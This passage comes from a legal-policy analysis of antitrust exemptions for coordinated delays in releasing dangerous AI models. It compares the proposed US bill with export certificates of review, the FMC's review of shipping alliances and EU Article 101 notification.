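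Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The burden of proof and the threat of treble damages should deter a crude cartel, but they would do less to prevent an agreement made in good faith that restricts more than it needs to. The bill makes the exemption depend on the companies' purpose. It does not require that a delay be no longer than the danger warrants, or that its benefits exceed the harm to customers. If 60 days of testing would be enough, a group that sincerely preferred a year could still get the exemption.

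Critics object to an exemption on broader grounds. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. On the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel, one expert wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead. Another warned that technical change could make a statutory exemption obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance.

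The more specific objection to this bill is that no one has to check a delay before it causes harm. Customers and smaller rivals cannot complain about an agreement they do not know exists. The Division receives the notice, but no deadline forces its short-staffed office to read it. If the companies later prove good faith, customers get no compensation for the months they spent with older models. When a venture files under the research act, by contrast, the public learns of it from the Federal Register, and injured customers can still claim actual damages. The bill removes both protections, even though it covers a more harmful kind of agreement.

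The argument from speed is convincing for information sharing, because a researcher cannot wait weeks to report a weakness, and the report does customers little or no harm. It is weaker for the 60-day agreement, because four rivals would need weeks to settle the threshold, the test and the means of verification. A short waiting period before the agreement took effect, like the one for shipping agreements, would add little to that time and would give the Division a chance to object. But even a short wait could defeat the purpose if a developer suddenly discovered that its new model could disable a power grid and knew that two rivals were about to release similar models. In such a case, Congress could let an agreed delay in release start at once and require a review soon afterwards.

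### The attempt to use the defence bill

The bill's sponsors had already tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The idea began with the Law Reform Institute, whose May 2025 draft protected information and assistance relating to dangerous models. In June 2026 Latta offered a longer version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It differed from the July bill in ways that matter for a coordinated delay.

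| | Latta's amendment, June 2026 | Senate bill, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or agreeing to one |
| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction under the measure | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| What officials need to overcome the exemption | Their own determination of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | For an injunction, the companies' failure to prove their purpose, or proof that overall risk is likely to rise |

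Read strictly, the June text protected discussions about a delay but perhaps not the delay itself. The July bill protected the delay too. It also removed the FTC from the procedure and no longer let officials end the exemption by their own determination. The companies gained on every row of the table, though the new test of overall risk gives the government one ground it lacked in June.

Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment in the Senate, which the Congressional Record printed on 13 July. The amendment kept the narrower wording on delays, but the notice would go only to the Attorney General. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means it was available for a later vote.

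*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. By then, the public call for a slowdown had made the exemption far more contentious. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the final text would contain an exemption, and neither S. 5105 nor H.R. 9914 had become law.

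## How does an export certificate of review grant immunity?

Under Title III of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, the US Commerce Department issues export certificates of review, which protect rival companies from federal, state and private antitrust suits, but only over their exports. Unlike a notice under the AI security bill, a certificate takes effect only after Commerce has examined the agreement and the Justice Department has had a chance to object. The procedure is an obvious model for certifying AI safety agreements, partly because CAISI is also part of Commerce.

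### The exemption of 1918

Congress first exempted joint exporting in the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918. American companies could form an association to sell abroad together, as long as it did not restrain trade at home or its American competitors' exports. Associations had to register with the FTC, but registration gave them no immunity. A court could decide, after an association had been exporting for years, that its activities had never qualified for the exemption. Judge Gibbons (1987), in *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige*, described this lack of immunity as the defect Title III was meant to cure.

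In 1979 a national commission on antitrust recommended repealing the exemption. It found that the act had not materially promoted exports in over 60 years, and that export associations mostly pursued "traditional cartel activities". Congress, worried about the country's payments deficits, instead added a second, more secure form of protection. The House wanted the Attorney General to issue binding opinions, while the Senate wanted to give the power to Commerce. They compromised on a certificate that Commerce can issue only if the Attorney General agrees.

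### From application to certificate

In November 1984 four chemical manufacturers, including Occidental and B.F. Goodrich, applied to export chlorine and caustic soda through a joint venture called Chlor/Alkali Producers International. They wanted to set export quantities, divide foreign markets among themselves and refuse to sell to foreign competitors.

An applicant must describe each activity it wants to protect and any antitrust concern the activity raises. It must also give two years of domestic and export sales figures for every member and disclose any exchange of information about prices or output in the US. There is no fee, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. The agency, part of the Department of Commerce, runs the programme and has five working days to decide whether an application is complete. Its *Export Trading Company Act: Title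 III Regulations* set the timetable after that.

| Deadline, in days after a complete application | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | Commerce sends a copy to the Justice Department |
| 10 | Commerce sends a public notice to the Federal Register; anyone may comment within 20 days of publication |
| 60 | Commerce sends a proposed certificate to the Justice Department |
| 80 | The Justice Department objects, with reasons, or counts as concurring |
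| 90 | Commerce decides |

The review period pauses while either department waits for more information, and Commerce can take another 30 days if the applicant agrees. Commerce may issue the certificate if the Justice Department doesn't respond, but if Commerce misses the deadline, the applicant still has no protection.

An applicant with a special need, such as a bidding deadline, can ask for a faster decision. Commerce has ten days to answer the request and, if it and the Justice Department agree, another 45 to decide on the certificate. It must still wait until 30 days after the public notice to issue the certificate. Chlor/Alkali asked for a faster decision but withdrew the request when the Justice Department said it could not finish in time. Commerce issued the certificate 85 days after the application.

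If Commerce refuses a certificate, it must give reasons. Under the U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce*, the applicant then has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has 30 days to respond. The applicant can also challenge the refusal in federal district court.

A plaintiff in an antitrust case cannot use a refusal to issue a certificate, or the reasons for it, as evidence. AI developers would value that rule after *Buist*, in which the plaintiffs rely on Amodei's request for a waiver. But the rule does not cover the application, and the public notice names the companies and summarises what they want to do. The supporting material is better protected than it would be in a request for a business review letter. It is exempt from freedom of information requests, and with a few exceptions officials may not disclose confidential business information if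 doing so would harm the company that supplied it.

### The four standards

Commerce must issue a certificate to any applicant that proves its export conduct meets four standards.

- The conduct must not substantially lessen competition or restrain trade within the United States, or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. This protects American buyers and American exporters outside the group.
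- It must not unreasonably raise, lower or stabilise American prices. This prevents exporters from creating a shortage at home by shipping goods abroad.
- It must not involve unfair methods of competition against other exporters of the same kind of product.
- It must not be reasonably likely to bring the exported goods or services back for sale in the United States. Otherwise American customers could end up paying the export group's price.

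None of the standards protects foreign customers. Nor do they let Commerce excuse harm at home because an agreement does some good elsewhere.

The Association for the Administration of Rice Quotas had an easy case for a certificate, because the European Union lets only a limited quantity of American rice enter at a reduced or zero tariff, and American exporters need a way to divide that quota. In 1997 the association applied for a certificate to divide it by open tender (Federal Register 1997), and Commerce granted it. The scheme still operates. A notice in the Journal of Commerce's *Classifieds & Marketplace* invites bids in October 2026 for the right to ship 7,153 tonnes of milled rice duty-free, with a minimum bid of $15 a tonne.

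If rivals met privately to decide how much each could ship, they would be dividing a market. The tender largely removes that concern. Any American company can bid and the highest bids win, so the association has little chance to shut out a rival exporter, which meets the third standard and part of the first. The quantity is a tiny fraction of the American crop and unlikely to affect prices at home. The rice goes to Europe, so hardly any should come back. The association distributes the proceeds according to total exports, so nobody has a reason to change what they sell at home.

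Chlor/Alkali was harder to certify because its members competed with one another in concentrated American markets. In such cases, officials worry that people who meet to discuss export prices will also discuss domestic ones. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act: Guidelines* tell officials to first treat the companies as if they had merged. If the combined market share is large enough to cause concern, officials consider how easily new competitors could enter, whether there are large buyers, and whether the companies have coordinated prices before.

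Commerce's staff measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 10,000 (100²). Chlor/Alkali's four members had a combined 14% of the relevant market for caustic soda and 11% for chlorine. A merger of the four would have raised the index by 140 points for caustic soda and 93 for chlorine. The staff considered these increases too small to give the members power over domestic prices. The staff also noted that the customers were large, sophisticated buyers.

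The certificate banned any discussion of domestic prices or output. It also required a lawyer to attend whenever members discussed prices, sales or contracts, and to keep a complete record. These conditions would suit a group of AI developers too, since their engineers might otherwise go from discussing test results to discussing launch plans.

### The protection

Federal and state enforcers cannot prosecute or sue companies under antitrust law while the companies follow the terms of their certificate. The one exception, in the U.S. Code's *Judicial review; admissibility*, is that the Attorney General may seek an injunction against conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

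Private plaintiffs can still sue, but only on the ground that the conduct failed one of the four standards. These standards replace the usual antitrust rules, so a court cannot condemn certified conduct under the per se rule. The court must presume that the conduct meets the standards unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. A plaintiff who succeeds can get an injunction, actual damages with interest, and legal fees, but not treble damages.

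Plaintiffs must sue within two years of learning that the conduct failed to meet the standards, and no later than four years after their claim arose. If the court finds that the conduct met the standards, it must order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. That rule could deter a speculative class action more than the loss of treble damages does, because a few named subscribers might owe millions of dollars.

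A certificate protects only the companies it names and the conduct it describes. Foreign companies can join a certificate as members. Members who agree on domestic prices at a certified export meeting still face treble damages and prosecution. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start.

### Judicial review in *Horizons*

Two chemical traders, Horizons International and Kenchem, sued in February 1985 to have Chlor/Alkali's certificate set aside, four weeks after Commerce granted it. They had not commented on the application. They alleged that Chlor/Alkali's members had long conspired to divide customers and stabilise prices within the United States. The trial judge let the traders gather evidence that Commerce had never seen, then cancelled the certificate and ordered the two departments to consider the questions that evidence raised.

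The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed the district judge in 1987. Title III lets a court set aside an "erroneous" decision, and the traders read this as a right to a fresh trial. Judge Gibbons held that the word meant only the usual review of agency decisions, in which a judge asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily or unlawfully on the record before it. If the record did not reveal the agency's reasons, a court could require officials to explain them. Objectors could not otherwise add evidence after the decision, because that would defeat the short deadline Congress had set. Commerce's staff had explained their reasoning, so the certificate stood.

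The decision makes a certificate hard to cancel, which is good for companies that have planned around it. It is harsh on customers and small rivals, who have 20 days after publication to notice an application and gather evidence about much larger companies. But they can sue the certificate holders instead of Commerce, and the court then hears new evidence and owes the agency's decision no deference beyond the presumption of compliance.

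The opinion also showed that the Justice Department had sent Commerce no written recommendation and that Commerce had treated its silence as concurrence. Gibbons called the Attorney General's role "de minimis". Title III directs Commerce to promote exports, so in this case the only department that gave written reasons also had a reason to approve the application.

### The record since 1982

There were 69 certificate holders in 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review*. The agency expected about nine applications a year and estimated that each would take 32 hours to prepare. Commerce spends about $100,000 a year on the programme, mostly on salaries.

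Certificate holders are mainly trade associations, farm cooperatives, export companies and bodies linked to states or ports. Because one certificate can cover many companies, the programme has protected more than 2,000 since it began. Northwest Fruit Exporters, for example, has held a certificate since June 1984 and had 71 members in the apple, pear and cherry trade in January 2025.

Even simple changes can take longer than 90 days. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2025) shows that Commerce took 142 days to approve an amendment to the fruit exporters' certificate that removed five members, corrected a company's name and changed which fruit three members could export under it. The next amendment took 165 days, by the dates in PolicyRisk's *Northwest Exporters Now Certified for Cherry Shipments Too*, though a long government shutdown fell within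 that period. The delays may not have broken the legal limit, because time officials spend waiting for information doesn't count towards it. They also did the exporters little harm, since an approved amendment takes effect from the date of the application, though a first certificate isn't backdated in this way.

The programme's website and its 2024 filing contain no count of refusals. There are probably few, because Commerce's staff advise companies before they apply and an applicant can withdraw before the decision.

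It is doubtful whether certificates have raised exports much. Certificate holders export more than $20 billion of goods and services a year under the programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company*. That is less than 1% of US exports, and it includes sales the companies would have made anyway. The 1979 commission's verdict on the older exemption adds to the doubt. There is better evidence that the programme provides legal certainty, which groups like the fruit exporters have valued enough to keep their certificates for decades.

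### A certificate for the 60-day delay

The four developers in the 60-day example could not get an export certificate today, because an application must specify "conduct limited to export trade" and they would also be holding back models from American customers. A delay that applied only to foreign customers might count as export conduct, since the act's definition of services includes "data-based services". But that delay would achieve little, because an attacker could use the model through an American account.

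Developers could more plausibly seek a certificate for joint action against distillation by foreign companies. They might agree on how to vet foreign customers, or on which suspected copiers to refuse. Chlor/Alkali's members also asked to refuse sales to foreign competitors. Commerce would have to decide whether joint refusals "promote and encourage export trade", the act's stated purpose, but developers could seek that decision without new legislation.

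To cover the 60-day delay, Congress would have to do more than replace "export trade" with "AI safety" in the present law. The first standard requires that the conduct not substantially harm competition in the United States, but the delay restricts what American customers can buy. The companies' market shares would make the conflict obvious. If each of the four had 20% of the market, treating them as merged would raise the concentration index from at least 1,600 points (4 × 20²) to at least 6,400 (80²). That increase of 4,800 is more than 30 times the figure for caustic soda.

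The standards therefore need a different principle. The redraft below would have Commerce accept some harm to American customers if the reduction in danger justified it.

| Export standard | Redraft for a coordinated delay | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No substantial harm to competition at home or to a rival's exports | "restrain competition within the United States no more than reducing the named danger requires" | A test of necessity replaces the ban on substantial harm |
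| No unreasonable effect on American prices | "involve no agreement on prices or customers, and no exchange of information about them" | A ban on specific conduct replaces the test of price effects, because any delay may affect prices |
| No unfair methods against competing exporters | "not restrict any company outside the agreement from developing, hosting, buying or selling an AI model" | "Exporters" becomes any outside company |
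| No likely return of the exports to the American market | "end for each model when the government completes its tests, and after 60 days at the latest" | A time limit replaces a geographical one |
| None | "be reasonably likely to reduce a named danger from AI by enough to justify the harm to customers" | Public benefit counts for the first time |

The 60-day agreement would probably meet the second and third redrafted standards as it stands, because developers would tell one another only that a model had crossed the threshold, and a fifth company could release whatever it liked. To meet the fourth, they would have to add a clause allowing a model's early release if CAISI finished its tests early.

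The necessity test would be harder to meet. Commerce would ask whether CAISI needs 60 days, and whether the developers could give hospitals and software companies early access to repair their systems. A shorter period or early access might reduce the harm to customers without increasing the danger. As applicants, the developers would bear the burden of proof on both points.

The last standard creates a problem that exporters don't face, because nobody can calculate how many attacks a delay will prevent. Commerce could work out Chlor/Alkali's market share from sales records. If applicants had to prove that a delay "will" reduce danger, as exporters must prove what their conduct "will" do, Commerce could refuse every application. The phrase "reasonably likely" allows for uncertainty. It also makes it easier for officials to approve a weak case, so they should have to publish their reasons,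 except for details that would help an attacker.

A certificate obtained in advance could cover every later delay on the same terms, just as Chlor/Alkali did not need new approval for each export contract. Even the expedited route would be too slow in an emergency, because it requires a 30-day wait after publication.

Congress would also have to change the rules on private suits. Under an export certificate, injured customers can still sue for actual damages. This exposes most exporters to little liability, because the standards are designed to prevent injury to American customers. In the earlier example, however, a delay would affect all ten million subscribers. They could claim $20 million by arguing that Commerce had misjudged the danger, and a court could weigh the evidence again with only a presumption in the developers' favour. Congress could make the government's finding about the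 danger final unless someone challenged it within 30 days, the same deadline that applies to objectors to an export certificate. Subscribers could still sue if the developers had lied to obtain the certificate, exchanged prices, or kept a model off the market after CAISI had finished with it.

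## What happens when a shipping agreement takes effect unless the regulator objects?

Ocean carriers, the companies that run scheduled cargo ships, can get antitrust immunity by filing an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent federal agency that regulates shipping between the United States and other countries. If the FMC does nothing within 45 days, the agreement takes effect and the immunity begins. To prevent that, the FMC must go to court and prove that the agreement is likely to do unreasonable harm. Exporters who want a certificate of review, by contrast, must prove their own case and have no protection if Commerce misses its deadline.

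### From filing to immunity

The FMC accepts agreements that courts would condemn under the per se rule in most other industries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ocean Common Carrier and Marine Terminal Operator Agreements* (2004), carriers may file agreements to fix freight rates, divide traffic and revenue, or limit the number of sailings. They may also agree on "capacity rationalization", jointly reducing or withholding ships or cargo space. This resembles a coordinated delay because in both cases rivals agree to hold back something they could sell.

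Carriers must file a signed copy of the complete agreement, written in clear and definite terms. Most also have to submit economic data, and a new agreement costs $3,980 to file. Within seven days the FMC sends a summary to the Federal Register and asks for comments. Anyone can read the agreement, but the economic data and the comments are confidential. Commenters have no right to a reply.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, an agreement takes effect 45 days after filing or 30 days after the Federal Register publishes notice of it, whichever is later. The FMC can reject a filing for being incomplete or lacking a required term, but not because it expects the agreement to harm competition. Some agreements take effect on the day of filing. These must give the carriers no power to discuss rates or cut capacity together, and the carriers' combined market share must be below 30% or 35%,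 depending on their other agreements.

The FMC can delay an agreement by asking the carriers for more information before the 45 days end. A new 45-day period begins when the carriers have either answered in full or sent what they have with an explanation of why they cannot or will not provide the rest. After that, only the federal district court in Washington can extend the review, and the FMC must first show that the carriers substantially failed to comply. The FMC also cannot limit an agreement to a fixed term, so an agreement that takes effect by default can last indefinitely.

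Once an agreement is in effect, the federal antitrust laws no longer apply to it. The U.S. Code also protects conduct that the carriers had a reasonable basis to think the agreement covered. If a court or agency later removes the immunity, the carriers keep it for their earlier conduct. Customers cannot recover treble damages even for conduct that the shipping statute prohibits. A similar law for AI would defeat the federal claim in a suit like *Buist* if the companies had filed their agreement and waited for it to take effect. But the FMC's definition of antitrust law lists only federal statutes, so Congress would be wise to name state law in an AI version, as the AI security bill does.

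### The reversal of 1984

Under the Shipping Act of 1916, a carrier that wanted to use space on a competitor's ships needed the FMC's approval. It had to persuade the FMC that the arrangement was in the public interest, which often took years, according to *A New Era For Vessel Sharing Agreements* (2014), an article by the law firm Cozen O'Connor that is sympathetic to the carriers. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, an agreement takes effect unless the FMC objects, and the FMC bears the burden of proof.

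| | 1916 act | 1984 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade whom | Carriers must persuade the regulator | The regulator must persuade a judge |
| Main question | Is the agreement in the public interest? | Is it likely, by reducing competition, to raise transport costs or reduce service unreasonably? |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The carriers get no approval | The agreement stands |
| If the regulator does nothing | The carriers must wait | The agreement takes effect |

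The burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose an alliance might lower freight rates by filling large ships or raise them by leaving customers with fewer choices, and nobody can show which is more likely. The carriers would have lost under the 1916 act but would win under the 1984 act. The default outcome matters even when the evidence is clear, because an overworked agency may not examine it in time.

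Carriers began sharing ships much more often after 1984. The change in the law probably helped, but so did the spread of containers, which made it easier to keep different companies' cargo separate on one ship.

### The first suit, against two ports

The FMC had the power to sue over a loss of competition for 24 years before first using it, in October 2008. It sued the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which compete with each other and together handled about 40% of the country's container traffic. Port operators can file agreements too, and these two had agreed to discuss and coordinate programmes to replace old diesel trucks. Truck exhaust was a serious health problem in the area. The case is a useful precedent for AI safety agreements because the rivals were cooperating to reduce a danger to the public.

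The FMC objected to a few parts of the programmes, including a Los Angeles rule that trucking companies must employ their drivers instead of hiring independent ones. It argued that these parts could cost several billion dollars in lost benefits by 2025. In April 2009 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Maritime Commission v. City of Los Angeles* (2009), refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the disputed conduct until the case was over.

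The judge required the FMC to show that the agreement was likely to reduce competition, that this reduction was likely to raise costs or worsen service, and that the change would be unreasonable. The FMC failed to show any likely loss of competition. Almost 800 trucking companies had signed up to serve Los Angeles, and new ones could easily enter the market. The two ports had also chosen different policies on the points the FMC was attacking, so they were still competing on them. The judge accepted that the programmes might raise shipping costs slightly, but attributed this to the cost of complying with them. An agency suspicious of an AI safety agreement would have the same difficulty separating the cost of safety from the cost of weaker competition.

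The FMC had also asked the judge to drop the other usual requirements for a preliminary injunction, but he declined, so it had to show irreparable harm and a public interest in stopping the programmes. He counted the programmes' expected reduction in air pollution against the FMC when he assessed the public interest. *Professional Engineers* rules out a public-safety defence to an ordinary antitrust claim, but a judge deciding whether to issue an injunction has more freedom and could consider the cyberattacks that a 60-day delay might prevent.

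A single suit in 24 years doesn't prove that carriers' agreements were harmless. The threat of a suit may have discouraged the most harmful ones, or the FMC may have thought it was unlikely to win. Under the U.S. Code, the FMC has the burden of proof and the judge may not let a third party join the case, even a customer with direct evidence of harm.

The FMC asked for the power to act against anticompetitive agreements directly, but Congress rejected that proposal when it revised the act in 1998. Representative John Garamendi later introduced a bill, H.R. 2710, that would have let the FMC block agreements itself and allowed third parties to take part. As of March 2026, the statute still gave the FMC no remedy except a lawsuit. Congress has widened the grounds for suing, which now include harm to competition in the purchase of certain services from suppliers.

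### The P3 alliance

On 24 October 2013 the world's three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, filed an agreement called the P3 Network. They planned to run their ships jointly between the United States and Asia, northern Europe and the Mediterranean, while each continued to sell space to its own customers. A separate company, the network centre, would manage the joint fleet.

The Global Shippers' Forum, which represents companies that send cargo, told the FMC that many of the agreement's provisions were open-ended, according to MHW Magazine's *GSF raises further P3 concerns with FMC*. On 5 December, the FMC asked the carriers for more information, according to a stamp on its copy of the *P3 Network Vessel Sharing Agreement* (2013). The FMC does not publish such requests, so outsiders cannot see all the questions.

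The review led to one publicly known change in the agreement. The original text let the three lines bargain jointly with port terminals, tug operators and other suppliers. After suppliers' interests came up in the review, the lines rewrote the clause to require separate negotiations and contracts in the United States, though they could still coordinate on operational matters such as berthing times. In *Commissioner William P. Doyle Votes on P3 Network Vessel Sharing Agreement*, Doyle (2014) cited the change as one of his reasons for not opposing the alliance. The FMC cannot impose conditions by its own order, but its staff may negotiate with carriers during a review, and carriers that want to avoid a lawsuit have a reason to make concessions.

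The commissioners voted 4–1 on 20 March 2014 to let P3 take effect four days later. They found that an unreasonable rise in cost or fall in service was "not likely at this time", according to the FMC release reprinted in Professional Mariner's *U.S. approves P3 Network vessel sharing agreement* (2014). The FMC acknowledged that the carriers might be able to cause such harm in future and ordered special reports to watch for it. In *Foundation for Commissioner Lidinsky's Dissent on the P3 Alliance Vote*, Lidinsky called the agreement "in effect a merger" of the three largest lines.

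China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) took a similar view and prohibited P3 on 17 June. It reviewed the alliance under merger law and focused on the Asia-Europe route, where the three lines had 46.7% of capacity. It calculated that P3 would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on that route from about 890 to 2,240. The carriers offered several rounds of changes, the last of them eight days before the decision. MOFCOM (2014) concluded that they had "failed to prove" that the benefits significantly outweighed the harm or that the alliance served the public interest. The carriers abandoned P3 the same day, although their American immunity was still in force.

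The different outcomes may reflect differences in the burden of proof, the markets examined and the legal tests. The burden of proof was on the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) in Washington and on the carriers in Beijing. The FMC's *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014) describes a review of the Pacific and Atlantic routes only. MOFCOM also reviewed the Pacific but found strong competitors there, and it based its prohibition on the route to Europe. Under its legal test, MOFCOM also counted harm to rival carriers and to ports that might have to accept lower prices.

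The European Commission is a closer comparison because the disputed route ends in Europe. It had told the carriers on 3 June that it would not open an investigation, according to MarineLink (2014). This allowed P3 to proceed in Europe, while in China the carriers needed a favourable decision. P3 therefore shows how the default can change the result, but it does not show that the FMC would have blocked the alliance if the carriers had borne the burden of proof.

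Maersk and MSC soon filed an agreement for a smaller alliance without CMA CGM. The FMC let it take effect in October 2014, and Lidinsky dissented again (Federal Maritime Commission, *2M Agreement Clears FMC Regulatory Review*, 2014).

### The Gemini Cooperation

Ten years later, the FMC let another alliance take effect while the commission's chairman still had unanswered questions. Maersk and the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd filed the Gemini Cooperation Agreement on 31 May 2024 so that they could share ships on routes between the United States and Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

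On 12 July, three days before the agreement would have taken effect, the FMC asked for more information. The filing lacked the detail needed for a full analysis of competition, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *FMC Issues Request for Additional Information Regarding Gemini Agreement* (2024). The carriers replied on 26 July. The second 45-day period ended on 9 September without a lawsuit, and Gemini took effect.

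| | P3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 24 October 2013 | 31 May 2024 |
| FMC's request for information | 5 December 2013, day 42 | 12 July 2024, day 42 |
| Effective date | 24 March 2014 | 9 September 2024 |
| Time from filing to effect | 151 days | 101 days |
| Lawsuit by the FMC before that date | No | No |

The FMC's announcement, *Gemini Cooperation Agreement to Take Effect* (2024), said only that the agency had not decided to seek an injunction "at this time". In *Statement of Chairman Daniel B. Maffei on Gemini Cooperation Agreement Taking Effect*, Maffei wrote that he had "questions and concerns" about harm to competition, but that the law gave the agency no more time and "no viable way to stop it".

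Two more of the five commissioners, Bentzel and Vekich, objected to the procedure. They wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Carl W. Bentzel and Max M. Vekich* that the outcome did not reflect their view of the alliance. They pointed out that the FMC had 90 days in total to obtain extensive economic data, analyse it and win an injunction. A majority of three commissioners thus let the agreement take effect without being willing to vouch for it. None of the three said that Gemini was unlawful, and with more time they might have concluded that it was harmless.

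### The carriers' reply

Carriers argue that alliances let them offer a better service at lower cost. A very large ship is cheap to run per container only if it sails nearly full, and few companies can fill enough of them alone. Cozen O'Connor adds that new ships have become so expensive that carriers may need partners to share the risk of buying them. P3's members predicted they would use about 9% less fuel and cut carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 33%. Maersk said in *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014) that its customers had lost a better product. Nobody could test these predictions, because P3 never operated.

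The carriers' other main argument is that lines sharing ships still compete on price. Doyle accepted this, noting that customers would still negotiate with each line separately and that at least three lines would sell space on every P3 voyage. The argument is weaker for agreements that reduce total capacity, because less space can raise prices even when each line sets its own.

The FMC can still sue after the short review period, once the agreement has taken effect and there is evidence of its actual results instead of forecasts. This safeguard helps less with customers who have already paid too much, because the carriers keep their immunity for the earlier period. It may also be hard to separate two fleets once the companies have reorganised their routes and terminals around an alliance.

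### A 45-day clock for the 60-day delay

If Congress copied the 1984 act for AI, the four developers would file their agreement, customers and smaller rivals could read it, and the delay would become lawful after 45 days unless the government went to court. The government could easily prove that the agreement reduced service, since customers would have to wait for better models. It would also have to prove that the reduction was unreasonable, which would depend on how many cyberattacks the delay prevented. Uncertainty about that number would therefore favour the developers, although it would count against them under the redrafted certificate standards.

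Forty-five days would be too short for a serious review. Officials would have to find out whether the threshold covers the dangerous models and excludes the harmless ones, and whether a shorter delay would be enough. If CAISI had to run a 60-day trial of the tests, the agreement would take effect before the trial ended. The FMC regulates a familiar industry, and it still took 42 days to request the missing information about Gemini. It may have waited partly for tactical reasons, since an agency that can restart the clock has little reason to do so early. Even so, the chairman still had unresolved concerns when the time ran out.

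If the review period is shorter than the time officials need to understand a filing, the review is little more than a notice. It would still be a better notice than the AI security bill requires, because the public could read the agreement and officials could ask questions. A short review can also improve an agreement, as the P3 carriers' revised clause on suppliers shows. But if the deadline passed without an objection, the developers should not be able to claim that the government had judged their delay safe or necessary.

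Court action would also be slow. The judge in the Los Angeles case took almost five months to rule on a preliminary injunction, more than twice as long as a 60-day delay would last.

The argument for automatic effect is nevertheless stronger in AI than in shipping. If officials wrongly allow one 60-day delay, customers spend two months with older models. If they wrongly block it, or are slow to approve it, a developer might release a model that helps someone attack a hospital. That argument supports letting a short delay begin without approval, but not letting a standing agreement continue for years because an agency once missed a deadline.

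Congress could therefore keep the automatic start and drop the rule against fixed terms. An agreement that took effect by default might last for one year, after which the developers would have to prove that it deserved renewal. By then officials could examine which models the companies had held back, what the tests had found, and how much of the 60 days CAISI had used.

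## Why did the European Union give up approving agreements in advance?

From 1962 to 2004, companies in Europe that wanted an individual exemption from competition law generally had to send their agreement to the European Commission, the executive body of what is now the EU, and wait for a decision. The Commission had to consider agreements from almost every industry, whereas the FMC deals only with shipping and Commerce only with exports. The Commission received far more agreements than its staff could examine, and it eventually asked the member states to abolish the system.

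### Article 101

The underlying rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which older documents call Article 85 or Article 81. Paragraph 1 prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Paragraph 2 makes such agreements void, so the parties cannot enforce them in court. Paragraph 3 allows an exemption if an agreement meets four conditions:

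- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that is unnecessary for those aims.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The 60-day agreement would probably fall under paragraph 1, because the treaty lists limits on production and technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct. The four developers would then need an exemption. They could meet the third condition if CAISI needed the full 60 days. The fourth would be harder to meet because of their combined market share, although they would still compete by selling their existing models.

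The first condition is the least certain to be met, because preventing a cyberattack is not obviously technical or economic progress. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) described paragraph 3 as a framework for economic assessment, not a way to set the competition rules aside for political reasons. But paragraph 3 does include a direct test of whether consumers benefit, while American courts, since *Professional Engineers*, can count only benefits to competition.

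The treaty left open who should apply these conditions. French law already treated an agreement that met certain conditions as lawful from the start, while German law required official authorisation for agreements between competitors. The negotiators compromised by writing that the prohibition "may, however, be declared inapplicable", which suited both systems.

### Notification under Regulation 17

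The member governments chose authorisation. The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) gave the Commission "sole power" to grant exemptions. National courts and authorities could find that an agreement violated paragraph 1 but could not exempt it under paragraph 3.

Companies had to notify the Commission of an agreement only if they wanted an exemption. They did so by describing the agreement on an official form. They could also ask for "negative clearance", a statement that the Commission saw no reason to act against the agreement even without an exemption. An exemption could not normally take effect before the date of notification, which gave companies a reason to file early.

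To grant an exemption, the Commission investigated the agreement, published a notice inviting comments, consulted a committee of national officials, and adopted and published a decision. By 1999 it had to publish both the notice and the decision in 11 languages. Each exemption lasted for a fixed period and could carry conditions. The companies could apply to renew it, and the Commission could revoke it if the facts changed or the companies had supplied false information.

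Notification also protected companies from fines while they waited for a decision. The Commission could fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for violating Article 101, but not for conduct that the company had described in a pending notification. The Commission could end this protection by telling the companies that, after a preliminary examination, it considered an exemption unjustified, but it seldom did so. Because the regulation set no deadline for a decision, companies with a doubtful agreement could benefit from a long delay.

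Some agreements did not need notification, including those whose only purpose was to develop common technical standards or to do joint research whose results all the parties could use. The Commission could exempt these agreements later, with effect from the day they began. Joint work on a test for dangerous capabilities might have qualified, but an agreement to hold back models would not have.

### The backlog

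Regulation 17 stated that restrictive agreements were "probably very numerous" and that officials could not examine them all at once. The Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, had warned in 1961 that authorisation might give the Commission too much paperwork and keep it from studying the important agreements.

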